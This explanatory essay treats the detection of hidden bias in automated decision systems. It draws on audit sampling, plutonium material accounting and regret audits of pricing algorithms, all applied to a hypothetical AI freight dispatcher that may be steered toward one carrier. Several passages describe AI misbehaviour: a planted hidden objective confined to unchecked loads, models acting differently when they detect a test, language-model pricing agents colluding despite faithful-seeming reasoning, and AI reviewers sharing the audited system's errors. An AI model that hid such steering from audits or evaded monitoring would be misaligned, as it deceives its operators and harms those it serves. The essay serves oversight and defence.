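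Auditors also have long experience with defensible choices that favor one outcome, because company accounts contain many estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. PCAOB's *AS 2810* requires auditors to look at these estimates together. If each is reasonable by itself but they all differ from the best-supported figures in the direction that raises earnings, the auditor has to consider whether management is biased. Another sign of bias is selective correction, where a company fixes the errors that hurt its results and leaves the ones that help. An operator could check whether the dispatcher also corrects mistakes selectively when staff report ones that lost A or B a load.

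A related procedure compares past estimates with what later happened. PCAOB's *AS 2401* requires it for significant accounts because hindsight can expose a bias that nobody could see when the company made the estimate. Checking the dispatcher's lateness estimates against actual delays can expose bias in the same way.

### Which carrier do the errors favor?

The reviewer can learn more from the same 300 checks by recording which carrier benefited from each error. Suppose the checks turn up 20 wrong loads, each about 3% too expensive. The projected waste is 20 × 3% × €66,667, or €40,000, which is a fifth of the tolerable error. Under PCAOB's sampling standard, a projection this small relative to the tolerable error is reassuring, so a reviewer who looked only at the total would probably pass the dispatcher.

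But 16 of the 20 errors favored A. If a careless dispatcher is equally likely to err toward either carrier, the chance of 16 or more in A's favor is

$$\sum_{k=16}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\frac{1}{2^{20}} = \frac{6{,}196}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.6\%$$

or 1.2% if the operator would have been just as suspicious of a lean toward B.

The assumption that random errors are equally likely to favor either carrier needs checking, because an error can favor A only on a load where B was the better choice. If B was the better choice for 60% of the loads, random errors would favor A about 60% of the time, and 16 or more out of 20 errors would favor A by chance in 5% of audits. The reviewer can estimate this baseline from the 300 loads because the right carrier for each has already been worked out.

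With so few errors, the test can also reliably detect only a strong bias. At a 5% false alarm rate, at least 15 of the 20 errors must favor A to raise an alarm. About 80% of audits will raise one if 80% of the dispatcher's errors favor A in the long run, but only 13% will if the share is 60%. A very accurate dispatcher may not even make 20 errors.

The close calls are more useful here because there are so many of them. A computer can pick out all 10,000 loads with nearly equal quotes and count how many went to A. If the two carriers were equally good choices, A should get about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so 6,000 would be 20 standard deviations above that. Hand checks still matter because they show whether the carriers really were equally good choices for those loads. For example, B's trucks may have been too small for many of them.

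A lopsided result could still come from alphabetical order or a missing fee in the cost formula. Under the FRC's standard, when errors share a feature, the auditor may check every item with that feature, bearing in mind that the errors may be intentional. The operator would pull every load on which the dispatcher chose A over a cheaper B, then look for what those loads have in common. It shouldn't dismiss the first few as flukes, because the standard allows an auditor to treat an error as unrepresentative only in "extremely rare circumstances" and after further work to establish that it is.

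### Why selection has to be random and secret

The formula for $n$ assumes that a wrong decision is as likely to enter the sample as a right one. A reviewer who picks loads that look odd may find more errors, but can't use the formula to draw conclusions about the rest. If the reviewer checks only loads above €1,000, the sample contains no information about smaller ones.

Predictable checks also make steering easier to hide. Someone who planted a hidden objective could confine it to loads that reviewers don't check, such as those below €1,000. The same pattern could arise unintentionally if the operator retrains the dispatcher on the audit results, because training would penalize errors only in the loads that reviewers check. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

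The operator should therefore draw the random numbers after the month's decisions are final, on a computer that the dispatcher can't read. Auditors make surprise checks for the same reason. The PCAOB's examples include counting cash without notice and watching a stock count at an unexpected warehouse.

Missing records need a strict rule as well. Under the FRC's standard, an auditor who can't check a selected item or test it another way must count it as an error. Without that rule, a dispatcher that failed to log its worst decisions would get a better result than one that logged everything.

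### Fraud, error and what audits find

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the international standard on fraud, applies to audits of financial periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026. The standard distinguishes fraud from error by intent alone. It warns that an auditor is more likely to miss a material fraud than a material error, and that procedures that work for errors may not work for fraud. According to the PCAOB, the main reason is that people who commit fraud usually hide it, for example by forging documents or agreeing on a false story.

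Under AS 2810, an intentional misstatement can be material even if the amount is small. By that reasoning, the operator should care about the 16 errors in A's favor even though the projected waste is only €40,000. But the IAASB defines fraud as an intentional act by one or more individuals. That would cover an employee or supplier who planted a hidden objective. It seems to exclude a bias that the dispatcher acquired in training without anyone intending it. An auditor might then treat that bias as an ordinary error.

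Evidence suggests that audits catch a modest share of real frauds. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers. Tips first exposed 43% of the cases, internal audits 15%, management reviews 13%, automated transaction monitoring 3% and external audits 2%. The typical fraud had run for 18 months when external auditors found it, compared with seven months when automated monitoring did.

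Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, reached a similar conclusion about large US companies. They studied all reported frauds between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection depended on employees, the media and industry regulators more than on auditors, investors or the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Neither study shows what share of frauds an audit would catch, because both include only frauds that someone found. The comparison is also a little unfair to external auditors, who look for misstatements large enough to matter to a company's accounts. The median loss in ACFE's cases was $104,000, which a large company's auditor could reasonably ignore.

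The figures for tips are worse for the dispatcher's operator. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and a company that replaces its human planners with software has fewer employees who could notice a problem. Customers supplied 21% and vendors 11%. Carrier B is a vendor and knows what it quoted, so it may be the first to suspect that it is losing loads to a more expensive rival. Giving carriers an easy way to complain would cost the operator very little.

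### When the reviewer is another model

A language model could review all 40,000 loads in place of a person who reviews 300. That would remove the risk of an unlucky sample, but the model could still fail to recognize a wrong decision, especially if it makes the same mistakes as the dispatcher.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, both accept a share

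$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both models. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% do.

Choosing a reviewer from a different developer helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models by training simple classifiers to detect, from each model's internal activity, whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from different families.

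Adding reviewers also has limits, because reviewers can share the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging cancels the mistakes judges make separately but not those they all share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared mistakes even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar errors, though the models it covered are now old.

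One check catches contradictory answers without needing to know the correct ones, but it misses the kind of error that steering would produce. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to each of two models separately. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. An operator could similarly ask the reviewer whether A was the cheaper choice for a load and, in a separate session, whether B was. A reviewer that consistently prefers A would pass this check by saying yes to A and no to B.

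The operator should use ordinary software to compare prices, because it can't share the audited system's preferences. It should use a model only for decisions that take judgment, and have a person check that model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrate less accurate models because they approve wrong answers they would have given themselves. It recommends measuring each judge's errors against known answers, separately for each model it judges.

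Discovery sampling also gives the number of checks needed here. If the model approves 39,500 of the 40,000 loads, a person can recheck 299 of those approvals at random, without seeing the model's reasoning. If all 299 are right, the operator can be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of the approvals are wrong. To test whether the reviewer shares the dispatcher's bias, the operator can add 100 invented loads with clearly wrong decisions, 50 favoring A and 50 otherwise similar ones favoring B. A reviewer that catches 45 of the errors favoring B but 30 of those favoring A is very unlikely to be even-handed.

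## Plutonium accounting: small losses inside measurement error

A reviewer checking a freight decision can look up both quotes and see which was cheaper. Inspectors at a plant that handles plutonium can't look up the true amount of material, because every figure in the plant's books is a measurement with its own error. They have worked for about half a century on how to tell a small, gradual loss from measurement error.

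The hardest case is a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium and uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, wants to detect a loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month. It treats 8 kg as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. A large plant handles about a thousand times that amount in a year.

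### Why the books never balance

For a chosen part of the plant and a chosen period, inspectors calculate a *material balance*:

$$\text{balance} = \text{opening inventory} + \text{inputs} - \text{outputs} - \text{closing inventory}$$

Suppose a plant starts a month with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 600 kg, ships 590 kg and finds 508 kg at the end. By these figures it should have 510 kg, and inspectors call the 2 kg difference *material unaccounted for*. The difference would be zero if nothing were missing and every figure were exact.

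In practice, a plant's plutonium balance is never zero. Pillay (1989), in *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory training manual, attributes this to imperfect instruments and samples, material stuck inside pipes and equipment, and waste that is hard to measure. The balance can also be negative, as if the plant had created plutonium.

The unexplained amounts can be large. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, recounts that in January 2003 Japan admitted a plutonium shortfall of 206 kg at its Tokai reprocessing plant. The plant had measured nearly 3% less plutonium than was estimated to be in the fuel delivered since 1977. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the fuel's metal casing, which left 59 kg unexplained.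 Lyman, a critic of the industry at the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

### The smallest loss a yearly balance can detect

If an amount $A$ of plutonium passes through the plant between two inventories and the relative measurement error is $\sigma$, the balance has a standard deviation of $\sigma A$. As in the dispatcher test, a 5% false alarm rate sets the alarm threshold at $1.645\,\sigma A$, and the true loss must exceed that threshold by another $1.645\,\sigma A$ to be detected with 95% probability.

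The smallest loss that the inspector can expect to detect is therefore

$$E = 1.645\,\sigma A + 1.645\,\sigma A = 3.29\,\sigma A$$

In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this formula to the plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho. Lyman reports that he used an error of 1%, the international standard at the time, and a yearly inventory. The result was 246 kg, which implies a throughput of about 7,480 kg:

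$$E = 3.29 \times 0.01 \times 7{,}480\ \text{kg} \approx 246\ \text{kg}$$

That is more than 30 times the 8 kg goal. The alarm threshold would be 123 kg, and a loss of exactly that size would trigger the alarm half the time. A loss of 8 kg would trigger it 6.2% of the time, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. To detect 8 kg reliably, the plant would have to cut its measurement error from 1% to 0.03%.

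Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms because the stakes are so high, but doing so would hardly help with this test. Even if they accepted false alarms in half of all loss-free years, they would have only a 54% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss.

The IAEA once used a relaxed target based on $E$ but left it out of its 1991 criteria. Some people saw this as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suspected that it concealed how little the yearly balance could detect, and pointed out that the expected error was still 1% in 2001.

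### Errors that average out and errors that don't

The 1% combines two kinds of error. Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2021), in *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards*, write each measurement as

$$\text{measured value} = \text{true value} \times (1 + s + r)$$

The *random error* $r$ changes unpredictably from one measurement to the next. For example, a detector that counts particles from radioactive decay registers a slightly different number each time. The *systematic error* $s$ stays the same for some period. A scale calibrated to read 1% too high will overstate every weight by 1% until someone recalibrates it.

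Suppose Rokkasho's operator replaces the yearly balance with 52 weekly ones. About 144 kg passes through the plant each week, so a 1% error is 1.4 kg. The weekly errors add up very differently over the year depending on their kind. (These figures ignore errors in measuring the inventory.)

| Balances and type of error | Error over the year | Smallest detectable yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| One yearly balance | 75 kg | 246 kg |
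| 52 weekly balances, all error random | 10 kg | 34 kg |
| 52 weekly balances, all error systematic | 75 kg | 246 kg |

Random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of weeks. Systematic errors all have the same sign, so they add up. More balances therefore help only with the random part when a loss is spread over the year. Recalibration helps with the systematic part if the new error is unrelated to the old one. With monthly recalibration, the figure in the last row would fall to about 71 kg.

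A sudden loss is easier to detect because the inspector can compare it with a single week's measurement error, whatever kind of error that is. Miller found that weekly inventories could reveal a sudden loss of 8 kg. The table's assumptions give a similar figure of about 7 kg, with the alarm strict enough to keep false alarms at 5% for the whole year.

A large plant has to shut down for about a week to be emptied, cleaned and measured. *Near-real-time accounting* avoids the shutdown by estimating the plutonium in the tanks while the plant runs. These estimates have errors too, and calculating balances more often doesn't shrink them. *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure* (Gupta, 1983) describes a simulated plant where the random error of one inventory was 2.1 kg. Each balance uses two inventories, so its error is at least 3 kg. Even daily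 balances therefore can't reliably detect a sudden loss below about 10 kg.

Sometimes the only way to remove a systematic error is to measure differently. At a Japanese fuel factory, also at Tokai, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994, apparently because powder had stuck inside the equipment. The operator's instrument for measuring the powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg, which is more than the 8 kg goal. The IAEA wanted the equipment cut open. According to Lyman, the operator refused until an advocacy group publicized the dispute, then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement. In November 1996, the operator announced that the unexplained amount was below 10 kg.

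### Adding up small deviations

A *cumulative-sum test* adds the balances together instead of testing each one separately, so a loss too small to notice in any one week builds up. Adding them also cancels errors in measuring the inventory between weeks, because one week's closing inventory is the next week's opening inventory, and the same error enters the sum once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign.

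The plain sum also keeps all the old noise. If a loss begins in the fortieth week, it has to stand out against 39 weeks of accumulated error. *Page's test* deals with this by starting again whenever the evidence points away from a loss. Write $D_i$ for the balance in period $i$ and $k$ for a small allowance that the inspector subtracts each time. The running total is

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + D_i - k)$$

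and the inspector raises an alarm when it passes a limit. In the made-up example below, the allowance is 0.5 kg and the limit is 5 kg.

| Week | Balance (kg) | Running total (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | +1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | +0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | +2.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | +1.6 | 3.4 |
| 6 | +0.8 | 3.7 |
| 7 | +2.0 | 5.2 (alarm) |

With a weekly error of 1.4 kg, no single balance here would cross a 5% alarm threshold, which would be about 2.4 kg.

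The *sequential probability ratio test* is similar but has three possible results after each balance: the inspector declares a loss, declares no loss and restarts the test, or waits for more data. In *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, Markin and Shipley (1982) compared it with two versions of Page's test by how long each took to detect a loss and how likely each was to detect a sudden one.

A fourth method adds up *residuals*, the differences between each balance and the value predicted from earlier balances. If a scale always reads 1% too high, the earlier balances contain the same error, so the prediction does too, and the subtraction removes most of it. But a steady loss present from the first balance looks just like a badly calibrated scale. Gupta's report says this test can't detect a uniform loss that occurs in every period.

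### Detection probabilities for sudden and drawn-out losses

At Gupta's workshop, specialists from Japan, the United States and West Germany compared such tests on the same simulated plant, which handled about 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. By the formula above, a yearly balance there with a 1% error would detect only losses of about 330 kg or more.

In one scenario, the plant had 20 daily balances without a loss, then lost about 30 kg over the next ten. Testing one balance at a time detected the loss about 20% of the time. The table gives the results for the other methods, all with false alarm rates of about 3% to 5%. The last column gives the results when the errors in measuring what entered and left the plant are 5.5 times as large.

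| Test | Smaller errors | Larger errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential probability ratio | 29% | 17% |
| Cumulative sum | 48% | 5% |
| Page's test (modified) | 80% | 5% |
| Sum of residuals | nearly 100% | 90% |

With the larger errors, Page's test was no more likely to raise an alarm when plutonium was missing than when it wasn't. Most of the added error was systematic, and systematic error accumulates in a sum just as a loss does. The sum of residuals still worked because it used 20 loss-free days to estimate the pattern of the plant's errors.

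The workshop then spread the same 30 kg loss over longer periods and tested for it with the sum of residuals. When the loss was spread over 10 to 30 days, the detection probability stayed above 95%. Over 40 to 200 days, it was about 25% with daily balances and 78% with balances every ten days. Balancing less often probably helped because each balance included ten days of losses while the inventory error stayed the same.

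These figures rest on favorable assumptions and mainly simulated data. The workshop treated the plutonium in unmeasured equipment as constant and assumed that systematic errors in the inventories cancel out. Thirty kilograms is also nearly four times the IAEA's goal. Near-real-time accounting improves on a yearly balance, but drawn-out losses are still hard to detect.

### The leak at Thorp

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (Thorp) at Sellafield in England lost track of at least 20 times the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA wants to detect, and its staff didn't notice for about eight months. A pipe leading to one of the tanks used for accounting had cracked, probably by July or August 2004. By April 2005, 83 cubic meters of dissolved fuel had collected on the floor of a sealed room. Lyman puts the plutonium in it at 190 kg. Livens and Bodel's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*,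 which draws on the regulator's later investigation, gives 160 kg. None of it left the building, and nobody was hurt.

The accounts gave a faint early sign of the leak. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the plant compared the material expected in each batch of fuel with what it recovered, and the difference was normally within 0.45%. For the batch processed in July and August 2004, it was 0.59%, which was easy to dismiss. On August 28, however, a sample from the room's drainage sump contained 50 grams of uranium per liter, which the company's board of inquiry later said only a significant leak could explain. The computer link to the laboratory was down, so someone faxed the result for manual entry, but nobody entered it until after the leak was discovered.

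On March 17, 2005, the accounts for the next batch showed a difference of 3%. An independent check confirmed it, but the staff still suspected a mistake in the complicated calculation, and the plant kept running. Managers did not look for a physical cause until mid-April, when the final figures for the other two batches came in at 3.9% and 9%. They found the liquid with a camera on April 20.

Other warnings had failed too. The gauge that should have detected liquid in the sump was stuck. It had raised more than 100 alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, and the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports that operators investigated only two. Livens and Bodel explain that most of the alarms warned of too little liquid, which staff had learned to ignore. The gauge had been giving that warning 85% of the time since 2000.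 Staff at every level believed that such a modern plant couldn't leak, so they treated each discrepancy as an error in the paperwork.

A similar leak in 1998 had given Thorp's operators reason to know better. It led to 28 recommendations, but nobody kept a formal record of which ones the plant had carried out. In 2001, the plant's owner and the European inspectorate jointly described near-real-time accounting at Thorp as "fully operational", but after the later leak the owner said that its accounting system wasn't designed to track material on anything close to a real-time basis.

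A better statistical test might have given a warning a few months sooner. That warning would have made little difference if staff had explained it away, as they did with a discrepancy more than six times the normal limit.

### One layer among several

A common reply to Miller's calculation is that accounting doesn't have to detect a missing 8 kg by itself. Inspectors also seal containers and put cameras in storage areas, and process monitoring tracks levels and flows in the tanks. An unbroken seal is good evidence, without a new measurement, that a container still holds what it held at the last check.

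Jarman and Smith (2016), in *Combining Inspection and Unattended Monitoring*, show that the detection probabilities of different layers are fairly easy to combine. If two layers work independently and detect a loss with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that seals, cameras and process monitoring together have an 80% chance of revealing a loss of 8 kg. Adding a yearly balance, which has a 6% chance of revealing it, raises the combined chance to 81%. Accounting adds almost nothing at this scale, so the reply works only if the other layers are very good.

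Nobody seems to have established how well these safeguards work. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) reports that inspectors made no attempt to count process monitoring toward their detection goals and had no agreed way to verify that an operator's monitoring data were genuine. Lyman adds that the designers of Rokkasho's safeguards credited their success mainly to full cooperation between the inspectors, Japan and the operator. Inspectors can't assume such cooperation in the cases that worry them most.

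A camera or gauge detects only the kind of event it covers, whereas a material balance covers losses by any route. Pillay's manual concludes that only accounting gives positive assurance that the material is still there. The leak at Thorp supports that view, because the gauge meant to detect leaks failed and the accounts revealed the loss, though late.

### Rokkasho today and newer tests

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant, under construction since 1993, has still not opened. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024) attributes the 27th postponement largely to an unfinished review of the plant's earthquake resistance. The current deadline is the end of March 2027. Jiji Press's *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) quotes the local governor as saying that completion will "definitely be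 delayed" again, though the national government says the date stands.

The operator of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant plans to separate the first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the six months to March 2028 and to reach 3.2 tonnes a year by the year to March 2031 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho*, 2026). At that rate, with a 1% measurement error and a yearly balance, the smallest detectable loss would be about 105 kg. At the plant's full capacity of 6.6 tonnes a year (Takubo and von Hippel, *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*, 2023), it would be about 217 kg.

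Newer statistical methods mostly refine the older ones. Shoman and colleagues describe the usual benchmark as Page's test applied to residuals, after a transformation that removes the correlation between successive balances. Burr and Hamada developed a related cumulative-sum test for losses spread over a long period in *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data* (2014). Burr and colleagues add residuals from individual tanks, so the test can use process data the operator already collects.

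Shoman and colleagues instead trained neural networks on a simulated plant to predict the normal readings in each area. A second algorithm, an *isolation forest*, then looks for unusual prediction errors by repeatedly splitting the data at random. Unusual points take fewer splits to separate from the rest. An alarm requires several unusual readings, such as ten out of the last 15. On the simulated data, the method outperformed the traditional tests, but only after the researchers had solved several practical problems. It has to learn from a period without losses, so a loss present from the start could look normal.

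### Keeping a balance on the dispatcher

The freight operator can draw up a similar balance in euros by subtracting what an unsteered dispatcher should have spent from what this one spent. If the estimate is off by 1% on €20 million of freight a month, the smallest overspend the operator can expect to detect is 3.29 × 1% × €20 million, or about €660,000. An estimate that omits a fuel surcharge is wrong in the same direction every month, so a longer record won't correct the error.

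Comparing the dispatcher with its own first months would cancel a constant error in the cost estimate, such as a missing surcharge, but it would also hide the steering if the dispatcher has favored carrier A since it was installed. The operator can avoid this by giving a random 5% of loads to simple software that picks the lowest quote, and using the same estimate for both groups. A missing surcharge should affect both groups about equally, so an extra overspend in the dispatcher's group must have another cause.

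Page's test suits a bias that begins on an unknown date, for example after a software update. The original dispatcher assigns 500 loads a day to two equally good carriers, A and B. Each day the operator adds A's load count minus 250 to a running total, subtracts an allowance of 2.5, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 100, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every 860 days. If A's share rises to 51%, the alarm sounds after about five weeks on average.

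The operator should also decide in advance who investigates an alarm and how soon. At Thorp, accounting staff had been worried for weeks before operations managers heard about it. An investigator who suspects a calculation error should have to find it before dismissing the alarm. If nobody can find one, the operator should take the disputed loads away from the dispatcher until someone has explained the result.

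## Pricing algorithms: testing whether choices serve the stated objective

To draw up a balance for the dispatcher, the operator needs an outside estimate of what an unsteered system would have spent. Researchers who study pricing software have a test that needs only the system's own records to check whether different choices would have served its stated objective better. They developed it because pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to.

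### Software that learns to keep prices high

The best-known demonstration is a simulation in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two simple learning programs competed as sellers. Each program chose among 15 prices, remembered only the previous round, and used Q-learning, which keeps a running score of how profitable each price has been. Their profits settled 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised them again. Programs without a memory, which couldn't respond to price cuts this way, earned little more than competitive profits. The learning was slow, taking about 850,000 rounds on average at mid-range settings.

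Pricing programs can also reach high prices without punishing rivals. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews other simulations in which programs with no memory settled on high prices because they made the statistical mistake of treating a market of changing rivals as stable.

The main evidence from a real market comes from German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations don't disclose whether they use it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behavior, such as faster reactions to rivals. Clark and Ershov (2023), summarizing the same research in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report that margins rose by about 15% after adoption. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when every station adopted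 the software, compared with markets where none did. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should have helped those stations too, so the pattern suggests that it weakened competition.

Language models can also keep prices high. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues ran the first experiments on this, and Hartline's review reports that their agents learned strategies that kept prices high. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which simulated firms run by language models divided up markets without communicating. Reading a model's reasoning is not a sufficient check. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers. The model whose written reasoning best matched how it set prices still charged more than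 the competitive level.

These results may overstate the danger in larger markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most studies have only two sellers, and that theory and laboratory experiments suggest collusion is harder with more sellers. A model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that collusion is also harder when some sellers are less patient than others.

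### Regret, computed for two prices

*Regret* is the profit a seller lost by not making a different choice. Suppose a shop pays $6 for a bag of coffee, and its software charges either $8 or $10. The table covers four days and assumes we know what the shop would have sold at the other price.

| Day | Price charged | Profit | Profit at the other price | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $40 | $60 | +$20 |
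| 2 | $10 | $48 | $40 | −$8 |
| 3 | $8 | $40 | $52 | +$12 |
| 4 | $8 | $60 | $56 | −$4 |

The shop made $188. It would have made $196 by charging $10 every day and $200 by charging $8 every day, so its ordinary regret is $12, or $3 a day.

*Calibrated regret* is the extra profit the seller would have earned by replacing each price, every time it was used, with whichever single price would have earned the most. Replacing $10 with $8 on days 1 and 2 would have added $12, and replacing $8 with $10 on days 3 and 4 would have added $8, so the calibrated regret is $20, or $5 a day. Choosing the best price for each day in hindsight would have added $32. Calibrated regret is lower because the software charged $10 on both of the first two days, and nothing in its choices suggests that it could tell those days apart.

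In symbols, let $u_t(p)$ be the profit that price $p$ would have earned in round $t$, $p_t$ the price the seller charged, and $\sigma$ a rule that assigns a replacement to each price. Over $T$ rounds, the calibrated regret per round is

$$R = \max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\big]$$

A colluding seller has high regret because it keeps its price high when undercutting its rival would earn more that day. A competing seller looks for the most profitable reply to its rivals' prices, so its regret should shrink toward zero as it learns. If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, their prices settle at an equilibrium of the game played only once. Threats don't work in that game because there is no later round to carry them out in.

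*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) shows with an example that ordinary regret is too lenient. Customers value each of two products at anything from $0 to $100. Seller 1's cost is $10 and seller 2's is $20, so the competitive prices are about $50 and $55. Suppose instead that seller 2 charges $66, and that seller 1 can recognize customers who value both products at $50 or less, charging them $30 and everyone else $66. On these assumptions, seller 1 earns about $17.80 per customer. The best single price would earn $17.73, so seller 1's ordinary regret is zero. But it would have earned another $1.31 per customer by charging $60 whenever it charged $66, and calibrated regret includes this loss.

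### Auditing a seller from its own records

A real auditor doesn't know what the shop would have sold at the other price. Hartline, Long and Zhang estimate it from the software's own random experiments. For every round, the seller records the probability of the software choosing each price, the price it charged, and the sales. Suppose the software charges $8 with a probability of 10% and would sell 30 bags at that price. On days when it charges $8, the auditor divides the 30 bags by 10% and writes down 300. On all other days, the auditor writes down zero. The average is 30, the correct number of bags, though individual entries are very noisy.

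The auditor may not know the seller's costs, and so tries every cost in a plausible range and keeps the one that gives the lowest regret. The auditor then adds a margin of error to that regret. The margin is larger if the software seldom experimented. The seller passes if the sum is at most twice a target $r$.

The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

$$T = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{m}+1\right)^2$$

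where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ the highest price, and $m$ the lowest probability with which the software tries any price. A seller with regret below $r$ then fails with a probability of at most $\alpha$, and a seller with regret above $2r$ passes with a probability of at most $\alpha$.

Suppose the coffee shop serves one customer per round, the target is 10 cents per customer and $\alpha$ is 5%. If the software tries each price at least 10% of the time, the formula gives 49 million customers. If that minimum is 1%, it gives 4.1 billion. As in the dispatcher's test, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as much data. These figures are guaranteed to be sufficient in any market, so a real seller may need fewer customers. Even so, the method suits large online sellers better than coffee shops.

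The 2024 audit works only if the software has some chance of charging each possible price in every round. A seller can meet this condition by having existing software pick a price at random in a small share of rounds. But bad prices picked at random lose money and add to the seller's regret, so more experimenting makes the target harder to meet even though it makes the audit easier to run.

Sellers may also have reasons to avoid certain prices, such as $3.00 when $2.99 looks cheaper. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop the requirement by assuming the worst about any price the software doesn't try. Suppose the coffee shop never charges $9. Customers don't buy more when the price goes up, so the shop would have sold no more bags at $9 than at $8. The auditor assumes it would have sold the same number, which makes the seller's regret over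 not charging $9 as high as possible. If the software tried no lower price, the auditor assumes every customer would have bought. The seller passes if its regret is still low under these assumptions.

Gaps in the records therefore can't help a colluding seller pass the audit, but they can make an honest seller fail it. If the software always charged $8, the auditor would have to assume that it could have sold just as much at $10, so its regret would look large.

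A more serious weakness is that the auditor may not know a seller's costs. In the market from the example above, Hartline, Wang and Zhang ran two Q-learning programs against each other for a million rounds and repeated this 100 times. Prices mostly settled at $60 and $65 instead of the competitive $50 and $55. Using seller 1's true cost of $10, the audit estimated the seller's regret at about $1.20 per customer. Using an assumed cost of $30, the estimate fell to about $0.30, because $60 is a sensible price for a seller with high costs. At a threshold of $0.60, seller 1 would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor thought $30 was plausible. Hartline and colleagues conclude that a regulator would have to investigate what costs are reasonable in that market.

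### Objections to low regret as a legal standard

Recent US court decisions require evidence of an express agreement before they treat high prices as illegal collusion. Programs that learn on their own to keep prices high have made no such agreement. Hartline and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators could require every pricing algorithm to pass their audit. Sellers could comply regardless of what their rivals do, using algorithms that already exist, and would not have to hand over source code. The rule would also be narrower than San Francisco's ban on rent-setting algorithms, which covers even those that increase competition.

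The main objection is that low regret on one side doesn't always keep prices down. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues studied a seller whose rival uses an algorithm with no calibrated regret. The seller's best strategy is to ignore the rival and draw its prices at random from a fixed distribution in which very high prices are common. The rival's algorithm responds by raising its own prices. Both sellers then earn high and nearly equal profits, and neither would gain by changing its algorithm. Prices can end up near the monopoly level without any threat, since the first seller never reacts to its rival's prices.

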